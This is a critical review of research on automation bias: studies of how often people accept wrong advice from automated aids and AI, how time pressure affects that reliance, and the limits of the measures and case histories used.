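In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon synthesized research on how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance. They then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all events it classified correctly. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

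Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was significant. They estimated a threshold of 65% reliability, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. One aid with 67% reliability greatly improved performance in a visual search task, while aids with 64% reliability made people worse at operating a simulated drone. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and the threshold could not have been estimated without them. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

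The 70% threshold is also of little use for judging detectors of rare faults. The waterworks detector classifies 98% of events correctly, although more than 95% of its alerts are false. A detector that never sounded an alert would be right 99.9% of the time. Both scores are high because of the thousands of harmless events that neither detector flags.

Rein and colleagues encountered this problem with Conflict Probe, a tool that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false or nuisance alerts. Its reliability was above the threshold when the calculation counted many of the aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, and below the threshold when it counted none of them. The share of alerts that are real doesn't depend on these pairs, but the studies showed no clear relationship between that share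 and how much an aid helped.

### Alarm floods and Three Mile Island

Operators can also receive too many true alerts to use. In an alarm flood, one failure sets off many alerts in a short time because the affected pumps, pressures and temperatures depend on one another. The operator may be unable to read them all or tell which one points to the cause.

A shift supervisor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania testified that the control room of the plant's second reactor had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. A new alarm would have been easy to overlook among so many, and the crew had evidently become used to working with lit alarms.

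At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, that reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater, which removes heat. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

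The crew took the light to mean that the valve was closed. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts that other instruments suggested too much water was entering the reactor. The crew therefore did not replace the water that was leaking out, and the fuel began to overheat. Evidence against their interpretation included an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water and falling coolant pressure, according to BTW Media. Operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to stop the leak by closing another valve.

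The data/frame account offers one explanation for the delay. Once the crew believed the valve was closed and the reactor had too much water, they could explain each contrary reading separately instead of questioning that belief. Inspectors also found many control-room instruments out of calibration, which would have made an odd reading easier to dismiss.

The crew misunderstood the relief valve's light and initially missed another problem. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running but missed two lights indicating that closed valves were blocking the water. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Eight minutes passed before the crew realised the valves were closed and opened them.

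The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. But it did not accept other investigators' view that operator error was the fundamental cause, and pointed to equipment failures and to training that had left the operators unprepared. It is hard to say how much the crowded panel contributed, because the relief valve's light could have misled a crew even if no other alarm had been lit.

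## How often do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

Frequent false alarms teach people to doubt an aid. An operator whose aid is nearly always right may instead trust it too much, because she has little reason to doubt it when it is wrong. Estimates of how often people follow such an aid when it is wrong range from about 4% to 75%, partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers count differently.

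### Experiments with a simulated cockpit

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick began to measure automation bias in the laboratory. In the first experiment that Skitka reported to NASA, the 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges. The table compares the half who had the automated aid with the half who did not:

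| The aid's behaviour | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Silent | 6 | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| Wrong | 6 | 2.1 (35%) | about 6 (100%) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Skitka doesn't give the "about 6" directly. It is what remains after subtracting the other two figures in that column from the total.)

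Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall because it failed on only a few events. It raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If those figures held for a less reliable aid, it would need to handle more than about 80% of events correctly to improve overall accuracy. The figures might not hold, since people may check a less reliable aid more.

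On average, the students estimated that the aid's instructions were about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust in the aid doesn't explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

A second person didn't help either. Skitka's next experiment had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together, with the co-pilot doing multiplication problems while also watching the instruments. Participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events on average and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and the number of people in the crew made no significant difference. Two people who watch the same screen may both believe the aid, or each may leave the checking to the other. Holding people responsible for their accuracy did reduce the bias in other flight simulations, according to *Check the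 box!*

### Complacency and attention

Researchers use "complacency" to mean that people check an automated system too little. They first studied it in people who monitored automated processes, while they studied automation bias mostly in people who received advice. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two share a cause in how people divide their attention.

Suppose the waterworks operator has other work to do and an aid that is usually right. She spends less time on the gauges and more on the other work. Nothing goes wrong, so she checks the gauges even less. When the aid fails, she makes an omission error if it gives no warning of a fault and a commission error if it names the wrong fault. Noticing a failure can draw her attention back to the gauges, at least for a while.

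Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that many people who followed wrong advice from an automated aid had looked at the evidence against it. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair, and 42 of them had an aid that offered a diagnosis. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis. The aid's first 18 diagnoses were right, and the 19th was wrong.

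Eighteen of the 42 students, or 43%, followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students who had no aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of the 18 had skipped part of the check, as the attention account predicts. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong but still ordered the wrong repair.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of these students looked at the readings without taking them in, and that others saw the contradiction but sided with the aid. Students who caught the error slowed down at the contradictory readings, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. This fits the first explanation, but the extra time may also be a result of noticing the contradiction, since people look longer at something they find odd.

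Whether someone is complacent also depends on how much checking would have been enough. Manzey and colleagues set a standard by identifying the readings needed to settle each diagnosis, usually two to four. While the aid was right, the students opened 93.5% of these readings on average, so a supervisor who saw only their clicks would have thought them diligent. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked properly.

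### Weight of advice and negative consultation

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells. She then sees an AI's estimate of 40% and changes hers to 30%. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

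The formula doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. Suppose the patient should get a treatment only if the true figure is above 25%. If it is 18%, her first estimate led to the correct decision and her final one leads to the wrong one, which is called a negative consultation. If it is 35%, the same shift corrects a mistake. In the 18% case, a weight of 0.2 would have moved her to 24%, further from the truth, but the patient would still have received the right care because only a weight above 0.25 changes the decision.

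Giving the AI's advice a high weight may also be sensible. If a person's errors and the AI's are independent and neither leans consistently high or low, the average squared error is smallest when the AI's weight equals the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. When both are equally accurate, this weight is 0.5. When her errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the AI's have one of 5, it is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. A person who gives such an AI a weight of 0.5 relies on it too little, even though she will make some mistakes by following it.

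The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the person's first estimate. If someone first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 21% and the person's final answer is 23%, the weight is 3. If the first two estimates are equal, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Averages can also mislead, since a group in which half the people ignore the advice and half adopt it has the same average weight as a group in which everyone moves halfway toward it.

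### Choosing the denominator

Even with yes-or-no decisions, a researcher has to choose which cases to count. Suppose people make 1,000 such decisions and the aid is wrong in 100 of them. In those 100 cases, people's first judgments are correct 70 times and wrong 30 times. After seeing the advice, they abandon 14 of the correct judgments and keep all 30 wrong ones.

| What the researcher reports | Calculation | Rate |
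|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations, as a share of all decisions | 14/1,000 | 1.4% |
| Negative consultations, as a share of decisions with wrong advice | 14/100 | 14% |
| Negative consultations, as a share of correct first judgments that met wrong advice | 14/70 | 20% |
| Final answers that agree with wrong advice | 44/100 | 44% |

All four rates describe the same behaviour. The last is the most alarming, but 30 of those 44 people would have been wrong without any aid. The first depends heavily on how often the aid fails, so it will be low for an aid that rarely errs, even if people accept all its wrong advice.

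Researchers differ on whether to call it overreliance when a person answers wrongly, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Ten used a definition that counts this case as overreliance, ten used one that leaves it out, and two used one that gives it a separate category.

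In most of these experiments, people gave a first answer before seeing the advice, because researchers otherwise couldn't tell whether the advice changed their answers. But answering first may itself make people less likely to accept wrong advice, since they have to look at the evidence before they see the machine's answer, whereas a control-room operator usually sees the alert first.

### Reviews and studies of professionals

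In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published the best-known review of automation bias in medicine. They reported that in 6% to 11% of cases, people changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing a machine's advice. They also pooled several studies and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Both numbers are easy to misread. If the 6% refers to all consultations and the aid was wrong in a fifth of them, then wrong advice changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in about 30% of the cases where it could have. The 26% is a relative increase, so doctors who would err in 20% of cases without an aid would err in about 25% with wrong advice, not 46%. In relative terms, the omission errors in Skitka's first experiment rose more than tenfold, from 3% to 41%, because the students rarely missed those events without the aid.

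David Lyell and Enrico Coiera later reviewed how the difficulty of checking a machine's advice affects whether people accept it when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports their finding that people made more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which a long run of correct advice draws attention away from the evidence.

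Experienced professionals can make these errors too. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, which were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

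| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice, which helped the radiologists, rather than with no advice. Still, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

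Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany to judge, without time pressure, whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage from moisture. Three of the six AI suggestions were wrong, and the researchers had not warned participants that any might be. Participants agreed with wrong suggestions about 39% of the time, with "not sure" counting as half an agreement. The rate was 29% among those with certified wound-care training and 46% among the rest. Tossing a coin would produce agreement half the time, so one can infer little about the AI's influence from the 39% rate without knowing how the same people would have judged the same photographs alone.

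Records from ordinary practice suggest that people also accept wrong advice from machines outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they didn't need.

There is much less evidence on language models that advise professionals. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. A paragraph of fluent, confident prose might persuade people more than a bare label, but *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no study that had tested this directly. Such a test would have to give people the same wrong diagnosis in both forms.

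The effort needed to correct a mistake also seems to matter. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Some people may therefore accept an answer they doubt because correcting it would take longer.

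### The West Point study

Armies increasingly use software that recommends targets, so it matters whether soldiers accept wrong advice as readily as students do. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

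Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they read what an AI or a human analyst had concluded and could change their answer. This advice was randomly right or wrong. The text described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing.

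The main comparison covers the five easier aircraft, which participants could identify from what they saw. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those trials include ones where the AI was right. For trials where it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, performance in the practice rounds, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

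Even the higher rates understate the influence of wrong advice, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong and who couldn't switch to the wrong answer. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance. If their first answers in the main task were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's. But people who are nearly guessing lose little by taking advice, and it may be sensible for them to take it from an adviser they believe is trained.

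The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. Across all ten aircraft, cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing, while the public switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference in either group.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but say they can't prove it. The academy also selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the comparison group. Chatbots came into wide use between the two surveys, so the cadets had had more chance to see an AI make mistakes.

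The task was also very different from combat. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, the AI appeared only as a line of text, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Participants had nothing else to watch, so the task lacked the competition for attention that is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's account. The survey also couldn't measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

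### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than an algorithm's. The same operator may show both this reluctance, called algorithm aversion, and automation bias, following an aid without question until its first visible error and ignoring it afterwards. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

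Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably much too high. About half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. The paper seems to count participants as rejecting the advice even when they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

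*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) provides stronger evidence against automation bias. In the experiment, 132 online participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "truck". Each person worked with a real image classifier that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. A colour scale showed the classifier's confidence in each category.

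All three classifiers made people more accurate, including the one that was less accurate than they were on their own. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy people could reach if they always knew whether to trust themselves or the machine. Participants came close to that level, so they can't often have given up correct answers for wrong ones.

The paper concludes that participants showed no automation bias, but it defines the bias as always choosing the classifier's answer. By that definition, three-quarters of Skitka's students showed no bias either, because they resisted at least one wrong instruction. The participants' near-perfect accuracy is better evidence, but the conditions were favourable. Everyone is an expert at recognising bears and trucks, and participants saw the correct answer after every picture, so they soon learned where the classifier was weak. Control-room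 operators seldom get such feedback.

### The Patriot losses and Stanislav Petrov

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen in the jet. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

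Twenty years earlier, on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly have begun with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

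The machine was wrong in each case, but the Patriot crew and Petrov faced different odds of a real attack. Suppose a warning is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than when there is none. If the odds of an attack were one to a million before the warning, a false alarm is still 1,000 times more likely than an attack. If the odds were one to ten, as they might be for a battery in a war zone, an attack is 100 times more likely than a false alarm. The crew and Petrov could therefore have reasoned equally well and reached opposite conclusions, so their decisions alone don't show that the crew had automation bias or that Petrov had better judgment.

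The USS Vincennes's shooting down of the airliner in 1988 has been explained in two ways. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected this. Under the data/frame account, the cause was a mistaken first impression. Both explanations fit this single case, and nobody can rerun the encounter with a different display or a calmer crew to see which is right.

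Famous cases also can't show how often people accept a machine's wrong advice. The Patriot losses prove that people sometimes act on a machine's fatal mistake, and Petrov's decision proves that they sometimes don't, but such cases become known because they ended in disaster or a narrow escape. The many times a crew rightly believed or rightly dismissed a warning leave little record, so there is no total to compare the famous cases against.

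## Does time pressure make people rely on the machine more?

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and nobody knows whether more time would have saved the Tornado. Researchers can test the effect of time pressure in a laboratory by giving some people less time than others while keeping the task and the machine's advice the same. They have run more than a dozen such experiments since 2008. Hurried people relied on the machine more in some experiments but not all, and sometimes the extra reliance improved their results.

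### When following the aid more often helps

Suppose someone searches aerial pictures for targets, with an aid that labels each picture "target" or "no target". Working alone, she is right 70% of the time when unhurried and 60% when hurried. When unhurried, she takes the aid's answer on 60% of pictures and uses her own judgment on the rest. When hurried, she takes the aid's answer on 90%. Her expected score is:

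score = (share followed × aid's accuracy) + (share not followed × her own accuracy)

| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right 95% of the time | 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85% | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% |
| Aid right 55% of the time | 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 70% = 61% | 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 60% = 55.5% |

Time pressure makes her own judgment worse in both rows. With the aid that is right 95% of the time, her score still rises by 6.5 points, because she replaces more of her own answers with the aid's better ones. With the aid that is right 55% of the time, her score falls by 5.5 points. Time pressure would not change her score if the aid were right about 73% of the time.

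Most of the drop in her score with the poor aid comes from her own weaker judgment. If she had still followed the aid on only 60% of pictures when hurried, she would have scored 57%, four points below her unhurried score. Following the aid more often lowers her score by another 1.5 points, since the aid is only slightly less accurate than she is when hurried. A lower score under time pressure therefore doesn't prove that overreliance caused it.

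The example assumes that she is as likely to follow the aid when it is wrong as when it is right. A real operator may notice some of the aid's mistakes. If she followed the 55% aid on 80% of the pictures where it was right and 36% of those where it was wrong, she would still follow it on 60% of all pictures but score 72% instead of 61%. Time pressure could therefore lower her score by making her worse at spotting the aid's mistakes, even if she followed it no more often.

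### Target searches and missile plans

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants in a simulated drone task looked for targets with the help of a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants depended on the aid more when they had less time. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance with an unreliable aid got worse under time pressure. Rice's group also found more dependence under time pressure in a 2008 experiment.

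Time pressure could improve performance because unhurried people had been ignoring good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes another 2009 experiment, by Rice and Keller, in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better. Those who did better must have caught some of its mistakes.

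Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might stop people from ignoring very reliable aids. In the worked example with the 95% aid, time pressure cuts errors caused by the person's own judgment from 12% of pictures to 4%, but raises errors caused by following the aid from 3% to 4.5%. This reduces overall harm if all errors are equally harmful, but may increase it if the aid's rare mistakes are the dangerous ones, such as labelling an airliner as a missile.

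Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped only with the hard ones, as the formula predicts. Someone who is right about easy targets 97% of the time when unhurried and 94% when hurried can gain little by following a 95% accurate aid more often. If she followed it on 60% of pictures when unhurried and 90% when hurried, as before, her score would fall from 95.8% to 94.9%.

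People can also use automation more without accepting its answers more readily. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), participants planned strikes by matching missiles to missions, with optional help from automation. When the time requirements tightened towards the end of the mission, participants used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not clearly change. They may have handed over routine steps and kept judging the results themselves. Because the pressure came late, part of the increase could also be due to participants' growing familiarity with the tool.

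### Advice before or after one's own look

In 2022 Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey published two luggage-screening experiments in which participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some participants worked alone, some had a highly reliable automated aid, and some had a less reliable one. In one experiment the aid's advice appeared before the inspection, and time pressure lowered performance whether or not people had an aid. In the other, the advice appeared afterwards, and time pressure lowered performance only among people who worked alone.

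Neither experiment found the overall gain that Rice's group had reported, even with the highly reliable aid. Participants with an aid also mostly did worse than the aid alone would have done, so they must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly.

People may look less carefully once they have seen the machine's answer. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had participants uncover simulated medical images with a mouse to look for target letters, and tracked how much of each image they uncovered. Participants searched less when short of time and when they had a highly reliable aid. Time pressure lowered the sensitivity of those who worked alone but not of those with the aid, but people with the aid were always less sensitive than the aid alone.

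This kind of protection works only if the aid is better than the person. Rieger and colleagues had participants search bags for guns and knives with limits of five and ten seconds. For half of the bags, an aid showed a green or red signal before the image, and it was right 85% of the time. In every 60 bags it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so "no threat" was correct 22 times in 23 and "threat" 29 times in 37. The aid lowered performance overall, which the researchers attributed to its moderate reliability.

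Swaroop and colleagues compared people who saw a simulated AI's advice alongside a logic puzzle to people who saw it only after giving a first answer. Participants played doctors and chose one of five medicines for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The best medicine earned one point, and another that worked but treated fewer symptoms earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, with a short reason each time.

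Participants under time pressure had a 60-second clock for each puzzle. They could keep working after it reached zero, when it turned red and began counting into negative numbers. Those who gave a first answer then had a 20-second clock for reconsidering it. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants adopted as their final answer.

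In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Overreliance on advice shown first rose from 51% to 56%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). However, people who had worked against the clock stayed fast after it disappeared, so many of the "unhurried" blocks were not really unhurried. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with clocks throughout or with none:

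| | Score, no clock → clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock → clock | Overreliance, no clock → clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% was significant (p = 0.008). But these participants lost only three points, the same as people who answered first, while people without advice lost 15. The advice seems to have limited the loss in both groups. Some of the recommendations counted as overreliance were second-best medicines, which still earned half a point.

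Showing the advice first also saved 14 seconds per puzzle under time pressure. At those average speeds, a person would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 22. If patients are waiting, the time saved could matter more than a two-point difference in accuracy.

It is less certain that time pressure increases overreliance more when the advice comes first. Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice first and by 8 among those who answered first. Based on the published standard errors, the 10-point difference between these rises has a standard error of about 8.5, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. There is better evidence that, among hurried people, those who saw the advice first overrelied more than those who answered first (p = 0.04). Another group saw a random mix of puzzles with advice first, advice afterwards and no advice.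 Its overreliance did not rise under time pressure; it went from 50% to 44%.

Some people overrelied more than others, and those who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues explored this difference among hurried people in the mixed group. On hard puzzles, the half who overrelied most scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster when the advice came first.

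Answering first can also make people neglect good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the same two orders for findings on clinical X-rays. Swaroop and colleagues cite it for the concern that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after putting effort into their own diagnosis. They also report that the order made no difference to how long people spent on the task, so answering first doesn't always take longer.

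Hurrying people's first answer may have a different effect from hurrying their final decision. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) tested the two separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants did spatial-reasoning and counting tasks, answering first on their own and again after seeing an AI's suggestion. They were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to weigh it. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

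Having less time to reconsider made people rely on the AI less. Participants generally kept their first answers, and changing an answer takes time because a person has to compare the AI's suggestion with what she saw and decide which to believe.

### High stakes and short deadlines

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared a time limit with higher stakes. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. People get only about 55% of these reviews right without help. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, but participants did not know this.

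Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The basic scheme paid 50 cents for a correct answer. Another also deducted 80 cents for an error, so someone who was right 55% of the time would lose an average of 8.5 cents per review. The last paid the 50 cents only if the correct answer came within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people more careful but not much more accurate. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's verdict. The time limit made them less accurate. They answered in about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without a limit, even though they could have taken longer.

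Haduong and Smith also measured how often people corrected a wrong first answer after right advice, and how often they kept a right first answer after wrong advice. When the AI's verdict came with an explanation, both rates were lower under the time limit.

Greater reliance on the AI can't explain this result, although Haduong and Smith suggest it does. If people had simply followed the AI more, they would have corrected more of their wrong answers as well as giving up more of their right ones. In signal detection terms, they became less sensitive to the difference between good and bad advice. But the evidence is weak, because in the statistical models that tested these effects, pressure predicted only accuracy, not how often people corrected wrong answers or gave up right ones.

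The stakes in that experiment were a few dollars. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) simulated decisions about killing people. Thirty-six cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. They had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation. In some scenarios an attack was clearly justified, in others it was clearly wrong, and in the rest they had to weigh harm to civilians or infrastructure against danger to allied troops.

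Participants attacked 96% of the time when the case for attacking was clear, 2% when the case against it was clear, and 60% in the moral dilemmas. The paper reports no significant effect of time pressure or AI advice on these rates, but they are a poor measure of reliance on the AI. In the clear cases, the rates were so close to 100% and 0% that there was little room for change. In the dilemmas, following the AI more often would mean attacking more after some recommendations and less after others, and these changes could cancel out. The paper doesn't report how often participants followed the AI.

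Salatino and colleagues report how responsible people felt for their decisions, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when people had 15 seconds to decide and 71 when they had 4. The paper takes the lower rating under the shorter deadline as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But the drop was only about two points on a 200-point scale, and people can feel less responsible for a rushed decision simply because they had no time to think about it.

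Salatino and colleagues also describe a more direct test from 2024, in which Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft asked people to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. People caught fewer of the system's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Most of these participants were students or online workers, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who worked in pathology, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with the predictions of a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

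The ordinary weight of advice can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between them:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores whether a difference is positive or negative. If someone moves her first estimate halfway to the AI's estimate, her score is 0.5, the same as her weight of advice.

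Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* gives almost the same figures, 0.49 and 0.55, but apparently from the same 560 assessments, so it doesn't confirm the result independently. In that paper, the countdown hardly affected people's confidence, which averaged 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a negative consultation when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing, but the AI's prediction and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) each. In these cases, the second estimates missed the true figure by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. They concluded that time pressure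 made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

The evidence for greater severity is weak. Each condition had only 19 cases, and they varied widely, so the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 if the cases are treated as independent. The true difference could plausibly be from about −4 to 21 points. Rosbach and colleagues report these averages descriptively and did not test the difference.

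The study's design makes it hard to tell even how many of the 38 negative consultations the AI caused. Everyone worked alone in the first round and with the AI in the second, and nobody repeated the task without it. An expert's estimates can also vary between attempts. Suppose the true figure is 30%, a pathologist first estimates 28% and the AI predicts 20%. Two weeks later she ignores the AI, happens to focus on a different part of the image and estimates 23%. The study would count this as a negative consultation, although the AI didn't influence her.

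Ordinary variation between a person's two estimates also raises the reliance score, because the formula counts a move away from the advice as reliance. Suppose the AI's figure is 20 points above a pathologist's first estimate, and she ignores it. If her second estimate is 5 points higher than her first, her reliance is 5/(15 + 5) = 0.25. If it is 5 points lower, her reliance is 5/(25 + 5) = 0.17. When both are equally likely, her reliance averages 0.21, while the standard weight of advice averages 0.

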